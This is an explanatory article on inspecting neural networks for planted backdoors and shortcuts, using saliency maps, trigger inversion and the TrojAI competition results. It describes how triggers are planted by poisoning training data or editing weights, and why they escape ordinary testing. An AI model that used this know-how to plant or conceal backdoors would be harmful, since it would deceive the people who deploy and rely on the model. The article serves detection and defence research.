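# Inspecting models for backdoors with saliency maps and input reconstruction

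## Backdoors, shortcuts and what an inspector has to work with

A backdoor (or trojan) is a behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Inspectors can use two kinds of tool to look for backdoors after training. Saliency maps score each part of an input by its estimated contribution to the model's output, and input reconstruction searches for an input that triggers the planted behaviour.

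The standard example is a traffic-sign detector. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, started from an image model that finds road signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied stop-sign photographs from the training set, pasted a picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit" and trained on the enlarged set. They did this three times, each with a different picture.

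| Model | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A buyer who checks average accuracy on a test set would accept any of the three. The middle column is less comfortable for the attacker, since the bomb model lost twelve points on ordinary speed-limit signs, but a buyer would need an honestly trained twin to notice, and someone who has paid another firm to do the training seldom has one. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. (That is one photograph, so it shows that the attack can work outside the computer and little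 about how often.)

A backdoor's trigger is the feature that activates it, here the sticker. Its target is the class or text the model then gives, here "speed limit". Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding samples and labels of their choice to the training data, but an attacker with access to the model can also edit the weights directly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target, which is 90.3% for the yellow square. A clean input has no trigger, and a clean model has no planted backdoor.

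Gu and colleagues state the attacker's aims as two conditions. Let F be the model the attacker delivers, F\* the model honest training would have produced, and P(x) a function that equals 1 when input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise.

- The accuracy of F on the buyer's held-out data must reach a\*, the level at which the buyer accepts the model.
- Whenever P(x) = 1, F(x) must equal l(x), an answer that the attacker has fixed in advance and that differs from F\*(x).

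The images in the buyer's test set contain no triggers, so the test set measures only the first condition, and adding more images of the same kind does not help.

### Kinds of trigger

Much of what researchers know about other triggers comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the triggers that TrojAI's test teams planted and those in the wider literature.

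The simplest trigger is a patch, such as a coloured polygon on the face of a sign. A trigger can also be a style that covers the whole image. TrojAI used Instagram-style colour filters, such as a sepia tone, which cause problems for any method that expects a small region to be responsible for the change. Natural objects can also be triggers. An attacker may pick "a red car" or "a person wearing glasses" and relabel some of the pictures that contain it, without altering the pictures themselves. IARPA's *TrojAI* programme page gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

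In text, the trigger is usually a word or phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", one of TrojAI's triggers. Readers are more likely to notice an odd combination like this than a common idiom, but users who don't know about the backdoor will sometimes type the idiom and activate it. Attackers face this trade-off in every medium. According to IARPA, the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it will harm the model's ordinary performance and make people suspicious.

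Triggers differ in scope as well as in form. A global trigger makes the model assign inputs of any class to the target class, while a class-conditional trigger works on inputs of only one class. To produce class-conditional triggers, TrojAI's test teams also put the patch on images of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the model had to learn the combination of patch and class. An inspector who guesses the right patch but tries it on an image of the wrong class will therefore see a correct answer. Some TrojAI triggers worked only in a certain place on the object or only in a certain colour, and some models had as many as four triggers with different targets.

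### Shortcuts

Models also learn unwanted rules that nobody planted. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. In the usual example, most photographs of cows include grass, so a model can score well on cows by recognising grass.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that an image classifier can fail to recognize an animal against an unfamiliar background. A commercial image tagger labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore and no animal. Those two pictures were chosen to illustrate the problem. To measure it, they used images from wildlife cameras, which stay in one spot and so photograph the same background for months. A classifier of the time got 19% of images wrong at locations it had seen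 in training and 41% at new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. The error at new locations was still more than twice the error at familiar ones, so the scenery around the animal can't be the whole explanation.

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot reveal a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when stars and moons could appear in any corner, because it had learned positions and ignored shapes. A rule about position and a rule about shape give the same answers on images with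 the original arrangement, so accuracy on those images cannot show which rule the network learned.

One of the cases they retell closely resembles a planted trigger, although nobody had set out to deceive the model. A model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

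With both shortcuts and backdoors, the model relies on a feature its owner does not know about, and ordinary testing does not reveal it. Tests miss a backdoor because the test set does not contain its trigger, but they miss a shortcut because the feature is usually present and leads to the right answer. For example, a model can identify cows by the grass that appears in almost every test picture of them. These findings are about systems from 2020 and earlier, but the problem persists. Reese and colleagues reported in 2026 that models often develop such weaknesses without an attacker, and that someone who finds one can potentially exploit it like a planted trigger. They call these weaknesses "natural trojans", and it is disputed whether an inspector can reliably tell them from planted backdoors.

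### What the inspector has

Someone who has downloaded a model from a public repository has the weights, so they can run the model on any input and read every intermediate value. They can also collect a few clean inputs of the right kind. They do not have the training data or the trigger.

Not having the trigger is an inspector's biggest handicap. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last feature-extraction layer of their traffic-sign models that became active only when the sticker was present. But they found these groups by comparing average activity on clean images and stickered ones, which required having the sticker.

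IARPA built its programme around this position. One defence against backdoors is to guard the training data, but developers increasingly train on huge public collections, which IARPA considers impractical to secure or monitor. Many developers also start from a published model and adapt it to their own task. Kiran Karra, a research engineer at Johns Hopkins APL, one of the programme's test partners, said that the best models are so expensive to train that people often buy them ready-made, and that those who do train their own typically use some data from elsewhere. The finished model is what remains to test in all these cases, and Reese and colleagues give this as the reason for testing after training.

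Adapting a downloaded model does not reliably remove a backdoor either. In 2017 Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model that read American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model was slightly more accurate on clean signs than its clean counterpart (74.9% against 72.7%), but its accuracy fell to 61.6% when the sticker was present. They also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular model repository, and found 22 entries with no checksum for verifying the file. Another model's checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this.

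Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and that trials of TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They did find reports of repository models that carried ordinary malicious code. The absence of hidden triggers is mildly reassuring, but the trials could have missed triggers that the detectors can't recognize.

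TrojAI was a series of competitions that IARPA announced in February 2019. Work began in 2020, an extension in 2022 added the repair of backdoored models, and the final report is dated January 2026. The test teams trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, ranging from tiny networks for malware detection to language models with nine billion parameters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes the first round, which used 1,000 classifiers of invented traffic signs. All were more than 99% accurate on clean images, and half had a backdoor triggered by a polygon. Competitors could practise on these models and were told which ones had backdoors. NIST then ran their detectors on 100 further models that it had withheld. For each model, the detector received the weights and some example images of every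 class, none of them from the training set, and had to return a single number, the probability that the model was poisoned.

A TrojAI detector's position is close to the downloader's, except that the downloader has only one file and the detector also gets a thousand labelled practice models. From these it can learn what backdoored models of exactly that type tend to look like. TrojAI reduced the number of practice models over time, in some rounds to one clean and one backdoored model. But by the tenth round, detectors also received the original clean dataset from before the triggers were added.

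### Four questions and one score

An inspection may set out to answer any of these:

1. Does the model contain a backdoor?
2. Which input sets it off?
3. Which output does it then give?
4. On which part of this particular input did the decision rest?

The competitions scored only the first question. A detector can answer it from statistical oddities in the weights, without running the model, and the owner may still not know what to watch for. Trigger inversion addresses the second and third questions by using optimisation to search for a change to inputs that makes the model give a chosen target. A saliency map addresses the fourth, for one input at a time. A map showing that a decision about a stop sign rested on a yellow square is strong grounds for suspicion, but somebody must first supply a picture with the square in it.

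The usual score for the first question is the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs of one backdoored and one clean model (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

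To act on the scores, the inspector has to choose a threshold. At 0.5, the detector catches two of the three backdoors but also flags the clean model that scored 0.6, a false positive. At 0.35, it catches all three with the same false positive. At 0.65, it has no false positives but misses a backdoor. The AUC is the same in each case because it summarizes the ranking over all thresholds. TrojAI adopted AUC for roughly this reason. Its first measure, cross-entropy, penalized confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent their time adjusting their detectors' confidence scores.

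A detector with an AUC of 0.92 can still be of little use in practice, because backdoors may be much rarer than in the competitions, where about half the models had them. If only one model in a repository of 1,000 had a backdoor, a detector that catches every backdoor and flags a quarter of clean models, like the one above at 0.35, would flag that model and about 250 clean ones.

False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, according to Reese and colleagues, and better calculations could not remove their causes. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two classes looks much like a model with a backdoor between them. Clean models also have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters after training to make the model get them wrong. If a search finds a small patch that makes a model classify stop signs as speed limit signs, the patch may be a planted trigger or a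 weakness that any clean model would have. The test teams made their models as accurate and as resistant to such alterations as they reasonably could, but competitors still had to build filters to remove false positives.

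## Saliency maps of an input that contains the trigger

Suppose an inspector has a photograph of a stop sign with the yellow square on it, and the model has classified it as a speed limit sign. A saliency map of that decision should highlight the square, but whether it does depends a good deal on the method used to compute it. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) sorts the common methods into three families, and one example from each is enough to show how they differ.

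### Three ways to compute a map

Let S(x) be the model's score for one class on the input x, before conversion to probabilities, and let xᵢ be one pixel of x.

The plain gradient gives each pixel the slope of the score with respect to that pixel:

Mᵢ = ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ

A steep slope means a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. The gradient takes little compute to calculate, because one backward pass through the network gives the slope for every pixel. The gradient does not measure how much each pixel has already added to the score.

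The method of integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline x′, usually an all-black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the slope along the way and multiplies the average by the distance the pixel has moved:

Mᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), so the map divides up the whole rise in S from the baseline x′ to the input x. Any pixel that matches the baseline scores zero. With a black baseline, a black sticker therefore scores zero, however much the decision depends on it.

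Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer of an image network. By that layer the network has turned the image into a stack of coarse grids A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which records where in the picture one learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average slope, adds the grids up, drops negative values and stretches the result over the image:

wₖ = average over all cells of ∂S(x) / ∂Aₖ

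M = enlarge(max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ))

Detail finer than one cell of the grid is lost, so a small sticker shows up as a large blob, if at all.

### A worked example

Take an invented target score:

S = 0.5a + 8 · max(0, t − 0.7)

Here a is the ordinary evidence for the target class and t is the strength of the trigger, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). The second term is zero until t passes 0.7 and then increases steeply.

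| Trigger strength t | Gradient on t | Integrated gradients' credit to t | What the trigger added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

For the bottom row, integrated gradients starts from a baseline where a and t are both 0. The slope on t is 0 for the first 70% of the path and 8 for the last 30%, so the attribution to t is 1 × 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which equals the amount the trigger added. If a is 2, the attribution to a is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the two attributions add up to the full score of 3.4.

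The gradient is 8 in both of the lower rows, although the trigger added thirty times as much in one as in the other. The gradient can also understate the trigger's effect. If the effect stopped growing at t = 0.9, the gradient at t = 1 would be 0, while integrated gradients would still attribute 1.6 to the trigger.

In the top row, both methods give the trigger a score of zero, which is correct because an absent trigger played no part in the decision. The map of a clean input therefore shows nothing of the backdoor, and a better formula would not change this.

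### What maps have found

The best-known success of saliency maps concerns a shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses in the test set very well. The paper used a fourth kind of map, layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. The maps highlighted the horse and its rider for one classifier, a neural network, but the lower left corner of some pictures for the other, an older type of model.

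About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag in that corner, and nobody had noticed. The map only suggested that the older model relied on the tag, so the researchers tested this. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures made the older model much less sure of its answer and hardly affected the neural network. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

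Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) so that a person can look at a few groups of saliency maps instead of thousands of individual maps. SpRAy computes a map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to a common small size and groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm. The algorithm also produces a sequence of numbers called eigenvalues, and large gaps in this sequence indicate how many distinct groups there are.

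On the horse pictures, SpRAy produced four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright pictures, tags on wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. It also showed that the neural network, which had looked sensible on horses, recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software added to make pictures square. Around an aeroplane, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed the network's use of padding when they went through maps of all 20 classes by hand.

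Both features were present in ordinary photographs, so the maps could show them. SpRAy would find no such group for a planted trigger if it were run only on clean images. However, attackers have to submit images containing the trigger to the deployed model to use the backdoor, so several methods inspect inputs as they arrive.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses Grad-CAM to find the region of an image that dominates the model's decision. It then pastes that region onto other images and checks whether they change to the same class. Most genuine objects don't change the class of every image they are pasted onto. As a control, SentiNet also pastes in meaningless noise, because covering part of an image can change its class by itself. It detected almost all of one set of 368 attacks. The tests included clean models attacked with specially designed patches, so an alarm means that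 the image is dangerous, but not necessarily that anyone planted a backdoor.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the region of a picture that most influences the model's prediction, then fills it in with a second network trained to restore missing parts of images. The model then classifies the repaired picture. If the removed region contained the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive, and the owner doesn't need to know which pictures were attacks.

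Both methods assume that the trigger sits in one place, and so fit stickers much better than colour filters. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, set out to drop this assumption. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Compute a map of the incoming image with a close relative of integrated gradients.
2. Compare it with maps of clean images, using a classifier that has only ever seen clean ones and flags whatever looks different.
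3. If it flags the map, take the features that score more than two standard deviations above the average and insert them into 100 clean images of other classes. If at least half of these switch to the same answer, treat the incoming image as triggered.
4. Otherwise, repeat the procedure at the next layer of the network, with the outputs of that layer's neurons in place of pixels.

The tests covered 409 backdoored networks for small images (handwritten digits, clothing, photographs of objects and German road signs). The method's fourth step mattered most for triggers that cover the whole image.

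| Trigger | Triggered images caught from pixel maps | Triggered images caught from maps of inner layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 pixel patch | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 8 × 8 pixel patch | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the centre of the image | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Instagram-style filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.0% | 98.8% |

A filter changes every pixel a little, so copying a few pixels into another picture would not transfer the trigger. Inside the network, the filter seems to leave a more concentrated trace, much as the sticker in Gu and colleagues' experiments had its own groups of neurons. From a map of an inner layer, the owner can tell that something set off the backdoor, but can't see that it was a sepia tone.

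Detection also depends heavily on the choice of layer. In 23 road-sign models, Kiourti and colleagues caught 98.9% of triggered images at layer 12 and 0.2% at layer 20. The inspector can't know the right layer in advance and has to try them all, which produces more false alarms. On clean models, the share of images wrongly flagged rose from 2.8% with pixel maps to 14.7% with inner layers. Few images in normal use contain a trigger, so nearly all of the alarms would be false. Each check also took about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction. Kiourti and colleagues' 96% AUC measures how well the method ranks images, so it can't be compared with the TrojAI scores, which are for ranking models.

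An unusual map is weak evidence of a backdoor on its own. With the settings used, the second step flagged about 70% of clean images. Inserting the suspicious features into other images reduced this to 0.5% for digits but only to 27% for clothing. As with the tag on the Ferrari, most of the persuasive evidence came from an experiment on the model, and the map was useful for choosing that experiment.

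### Checking maps against planted triggers

A planted trigger makes it possible to check a saliency map, because the experimenter knows which pixels caused the wrong answer. With an ordinary photograph, nobody knows what the correct map would look like. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used planted triggers to evaluate seven saliency methods on 36 backdoored models. The models used three designs from 2012 to 2015 (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Half had one target class and a grey square trigger 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight target classes each, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape.

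The seven methods included the plain gradient and Grad-CAM but not integrated gradients. Three others worked by altering parts of the image and measuring the output. One of these, LIME, covers various parts of the image, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses that model's weights as the map.

Lin and colleagues graded each map by drawing a box around the highlighted area and computing two scores. The overlap is the area shared by the box and the true trigger, divided by the total area they cover. A box that fits exactly scores 1, and one that contains the trigger but is twice as large scores 0.5. The recovery rate is the share of images that return to the correct class when the original pixels replace those inside the box. Each cell below gives the overlap, then the recovery rate.

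| Model and trigger | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 20-pixel square in the corner | 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.26 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.98 |
| VGG-16, 60-pixel square in the corner | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.43 / 0.60 |
| ResNet-50, 20-pixel square in the corner | 0.26 / 0.56 | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 0.97 |
| AlexNet, 60-pixel square in random places | 0.74 / 0.98 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.42 / 0.64 |

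The two scores can differ sharply. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM recovered every image but had an overlap of only 0.16, because its large blob covered the whole trigger and a lot of background. Such a map is fine for removing triggers, as Februus does, but much less useful for learning what the trigger looks like.

No method was best throughout. LIME had the best recovery rate on 8 of the 18 single-target models and on 14 of the 18 others. But on the single-target models, its overlap scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.57 and were the highest on only one of the 18. These scores don't support the abstract's conclusion that only one method can uncover the entire trigger. The plain gradient did well on AlexNet, but on VGG-16 it tended to outline large squares and miss the middle.

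Some of the errors would badly mislead a person. In one example, a model correctly recognised a harvester in a field, and the map highlighted it. Adding a yellow square to the corner changed the model's answer to "tench" (a fish), and the map highlighted the hay instead of the square, which anyone looking at the picture would have noticed sooner without the map.

In some AlexNet images, the box covered almost the whole trigger, but the few pixels outside it were enough to keep the backdoor active. Lin and colleagues conclude that cleaning inputs with saliency maps is difficult. Their test was an easy version of the task, because they could restore the original pixels, while Februus has to generate them. Part of the low overlap may come from how it was measured. A single box has to enclose every highlighted edge, so one stray spot in the opposite corner makes the box much larger than the trigger.

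Yang and colleagues raise a related objection, that this kind of grading is too blunt. They also argue that Lin's design doesn't guarantee that the trigger alone changed the answer. Their benchmark, BackX, ranks individual pixels. They take a triggered image, find the top k per cent of pixels in its saliency map, replace only those with the matching pixels from the clean original and run the model again. If the map highlights the trigger, the attack success rate should fall quickly as k grows. They also measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are in that top k per cent.

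They tested nine methods on ResNet models for small photographs, road signs and large photographs. One type of trigger was a watermark blended into the image at half strength, and the other was an invisible pattern computed separately for each image. Before any repair, the attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time.

With the watermark, methods from the gradient and integrated-gradient families generally did better than the Grad-CAM family. Plain gradients and their variants did best on the small photographs. Integrated-gradient methods did best on road signs, and their results varied less from one dataset to the next. Triggers did not become easier to find as they became more visible, and invisible triggers were not clearly harder to find. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns an obvious trigger with little adjustment of its weights, which leaves less for a map to pick up. That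 explanation is a guess, but the result is a reason to doubt that saliency maps are most reliable on the most obvious triggers.

The finding on invisible triggers deserves some caution. Yang and colleagues left out invisible triggers on large photographs because replacing pixels at random was enough to disable the triggers. When a trigger is this easy to disable, a fall in the attack success rate is poor evidence that a saliency map has located it.

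The two benchmarks are hard to combine into one ranking, mainly because they tested different methods and triggers. BackX left out LIME and other methods that alter the picture, on the grounds that they are slow and unreliable, and Lin and colleagues left out integrated gradients. One benchmark used solid squares as triggers, and the other used faint patterns.

Results also depend on a saliency method's settings. In BackX, gradient methods worked better when Yang and colleagues ignored the sign of each pixel's score, and Grad-CAM tended to work better on probabilities than on raw scores. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the integrated-gradient family used probabilities or raw scores. An inspector who reads only that "Grad-CAM found the trigger" can't tell how much the result depended on these settings.

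The two benchmarks do agree that results from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM vary with the design of the network. They also agree that Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by a sharpened version of the gradient, locates triggers better than Grad-CAM alone. In Lin's tests, its overlap with the trigger was 73% higher on average.

### Does the map depend on the model?

A map can also highlight a sticker only because it has sharp edges, which some methods highlight in any picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two checks for this problem. The first replaces the model's weights with random numbers, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and computes the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if the map hardly changes, the original map can't have shown what the network learned. The second compares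 maps from a model trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation (the sharpened gradient) and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps Adebayo and colleagues found not to depend on the weights or the training data. This raises doubts about the benchmarks, in which Guided Grad-CAM was among the better methods. It may have scored well partly because it traces edges, and a grey square in the corner of a photograph has little besides edges.

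*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the check and argues that its outcome depends on the images. The study used pictures that combined two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained models to name only one. The maps then highlighted the object that determined the label and looked quite different from the maps of a random network, so both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed.

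So a method that fails the 2018 version may still be useful on pictures where the relevant and irrelevant parts are clearly separate, as they roughly are in a photograph of a stickered stop sign. An inspector can easily test the method on a particular model by randomising the weights of a copy, computing the map for the same photograph and checking whether the square still stands out. If it does, the original map is no evidence of a backdoor. An attacker who controls the training can also make a model produce misleading maps.

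The trigger tests described here all used convolutional networks from before 2025. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which split the picture into patches and lack the convolutional grids that Grad-CAM was designed for. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the randomisation check for HiT, a transformer built to be easier to interpret. HiT's maps changed a great deal as its weights became random, so they depend on what the model has learned. The check involved no planted triggers, and a map that passes it can still highlight parts of the image other than the trigger.

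## Saliency maps when no triggered input is at hand

Someone who has downloaded a model and has only clean photographs to test it with runs into a simple argument:

1. A saliency map explains one decision about one input.
2. None of the inspector's inputs contains the trigger.
3. A map can therefore reveal the backdoor only if the backdoor also changes how the model processes clean inputs.

A real network may recognise the trigger with neurons that it also uses for other things, unlike the network in the last section's worked example. A backdoor might therefore leave traces in the saliency maps of ordinary pictures, and several research groups have looked for them.

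The second step of the argument can also fail, because people who train their own model on public data still have that data, including any poisoned samples. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*. They trained a small network to label records of network traffic as benign or malicious, and planted a trigger in 1% of the records. The trigger was a maximum "time to live" of 66. Time to live is a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, and its maximum otherwise ranged from 62 to 64.

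For each record, the method multiplies each input feature's value by its gradient to get the feature's contribution to the output. It then groups records with similar contributions, much as SpRAy groups saliency maps. Among the records that the model classified as benign, one group contained 3,233 records, all with the value 66. The other contained about 38,600 records, only three of which had that value.

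To remove the backdoor, Høyheim and his co-authors looked at active paths, the chains of weights that lead from an input feature to the output through neurons switched on for a given record. They deleted the first weights on the active paths that typically led from the trigger feature in the suspicious group. The model's accuracy rose from 5% to 91% on triggered malicious traffic and stayed at 99.3% on clean traffic.

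A trigger that used two features was harder to isolate, and 430 of its 3,573 records ended up in the main group. The method also can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or an ordinary correlation between features, so an analyst has to decide whether the feature should matter. It can't help someone who downloads a model without its data.

### Comparing classes within one model

An inspector can compute a saliency map for any class, including classes that the model rejected. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, do this for every class on a set of clean images. They use the plain gradient but keep only positive values as it passes back through the network. In a backdoored model, they expect the target's map to highlight the place where the trigger would go, whatever the picture shows. They score each class's maps, M, on three features:

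- Sparseness, Σ|Mᵢⱼ|, is the sum of the whole map. It is low if the map highlights very little.
- Smoothness, Σ|∇²Mᵢⱼ|, measures how abruptly the map changes between neighbouring pixels. It is low if the highlighted pixels form a compact patch.
- Persistence compares maps of the same class on different images, after reducing them to ones and zeros. For two images, it is the number of pixels on which the maps differ.

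The target class should have a low score on all three. NeuronInspect takes a weighted sum of the scores for each class and looks for outliers. Suppose the sums for five classes are 4, 10, 11, 12 and 13. The median is 11, the distances from it are 7, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the median of these distances is 1. Dividing the first class's distance by this median distance gives it an anomaly index of 7. NeuronInspect flags any class whose sum is below the median and whose index is above 2.

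Huang and colleagues tested 20 combinations of trigger pattern, position and size on German road signs. NeuronInspect flagged only the correct class in all 20, with an index between 3.0 and 4.0, compared with 1.3 for a clean model. Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion method, flagged only the correct class in 11 of the 20 and took ten times as long. NeuronInspect detected a faint trigger covering the whole picture by a smaller margin, with an index of 2.24.

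These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The tests included only two clean models, one for road signs and one for handwritten digits, which is far too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms. The clean digit model had an index of 1.77, not far below the threshold. The features are also unreliable on their own. On one road-sign model, sparseness alone and smoothness alone flagged nothing, while persistence alone flagged the target class and, wrongly, two others. The weights that combine the features differed between the two datasets, and an inspector with an unfamiliar model would have to guess them. An outlier rule also needs enough classes for one to stand out, and the models in TrojAI's first round had only five.

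*Rethinking interpretation* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) computes one map per class instead of one per image. The map is meant to show what the model associates with that class. It starts as a black image. In each round, the method subtracts the current map from 128 images, computes the gradient for the chosen class on each altered image and averages the gradients. It then uses the average to adjust the map so that it pushes the images further towards the class. A limit on the map's overall size stops a few influential pixels from dominating, and recognisable shapes emerge. After 650 rounds, a clean-up step suppresses the parts of the map that the network's inner layers hardly respond to, and the whole cycle runs again.

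They tried this on three backdoored VGG-16 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One model classified any picture with a Nike sign as a castle, and its saliency maps for "castle" contained a recognisable outline of the sign.

This method gives the most direct result of any here, since the inspector sees the trigger. But Akhtar and Jalwana knew which class to look at and what shape to expect, and they judged the maps by eye. They did not cover invisible triggers. One map took about 19 minutes on a VGG-16, so checking all 1,000 classes would take about 13 days on a single graphics card. Although the method is called a saliency map, it is close to trigger inversion, because it searches for one change that moves many images to a chosen class.

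### Learning the trace from other models

A second group of methods collects evidence from clean inputs and leaves it to a trained classifier to decide what a backdoor looks like. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, look inside the network, at the last layer of neurons before the output. They ask how much each neuron contributed towards a class that the model did not choose. For class k and neuron z, they average this over a set X of clean images:

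α(k, z) = (1/|X|) Σ Attr(x, k, z), summed over the images x in X

Attr is an ordinary attribution method such as integrated gradients. Sikka and his co-authors argue that a trigger that has to work reliably despite small changes in its appearance ends up concentrated in a few neurons, which they call "ghost neurons". In their examples, these neurons also responded to ordinary features of the target class, so they got high attribution scores for that class even on clean images.

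A neuron that simply recognises the class could also score highly, so the method next tests the highest-scoring neurons. It switches them on one after another, at twice the largest activation in the layer, and records the model's accuracy on clean images after each step. Accuracy declines gradually in a clean model but should collapse after a few neurons in a backdoored one, because those neurons send every image to the target class. This produces one curve per class. A second network, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, estimates the chance of a backdoor from all the curves.

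| Set of models | AUC |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 3 network designs | 0.95 |
| TrojAI round 1: polygon triggers, 3 designs | 0.89 |
| TrojAI round 2: polygons and colour filters, 23 designs | 0.75 |
| TrojAI round 3: as round 2, with models trained to resist adversarial examples | 0.72 |

The scores fall as the models become more varied. Within round 2, a version of the detector reached an AUC of 0.83 for polygon triggers and 0.65 for filters, which are harder to tie to a few neurons. The number of classes on which the trigger worked mattered even more. The AUC was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, but 0.55, close to guessing, when it worked on only one. An attacker who wants only stop signs misread would choose a trigger that works on one class. The detector also did worse when less of the training data was poisoned (0.62 against 0.78), and real attackers have good reason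 to poison as little as possible.

Much better results come from reinforcement learning, in which a model (called an agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. In LavaWorld, one of TrojAI's test environments, for example, the agent has to avoid lava. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for backdoored agents. According to Reese and colleagues, the detector runs the agent on clean situations and computes the gradients, with respect to the input, of the agent's score for each possible action and its estimate of future reward. It passes these gradients, along with a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the actions, to a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents.

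In their example, the clean agent's map has strong negative values that count against stepping into the lava, and the backdoored agent's map lacks them. The detector had an AUC of 0.99 in LavaWorld and, without retuning, 0.98 in a randomised version. Both sets of agents date from 2023.

One possible reason for the gap between 0.98 and 0.72 is the kind of trigger. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025) describes backdoors for agents in the same two environments, with triggers that can occur naturally in the agent's surroundings. It argues that such triggers are more dangerous because an attacker can easily activate them once the agent is in use. But if a trigger is a normal feature of the environment, a large sample of "clean" situations may include it or something close to it, which gives the inspector a better chance than with a sticker. Another possible reason is that the agents within a round are more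 alike than image classifiers of 23 different designs. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right.

### How much do clean models differ from one another?

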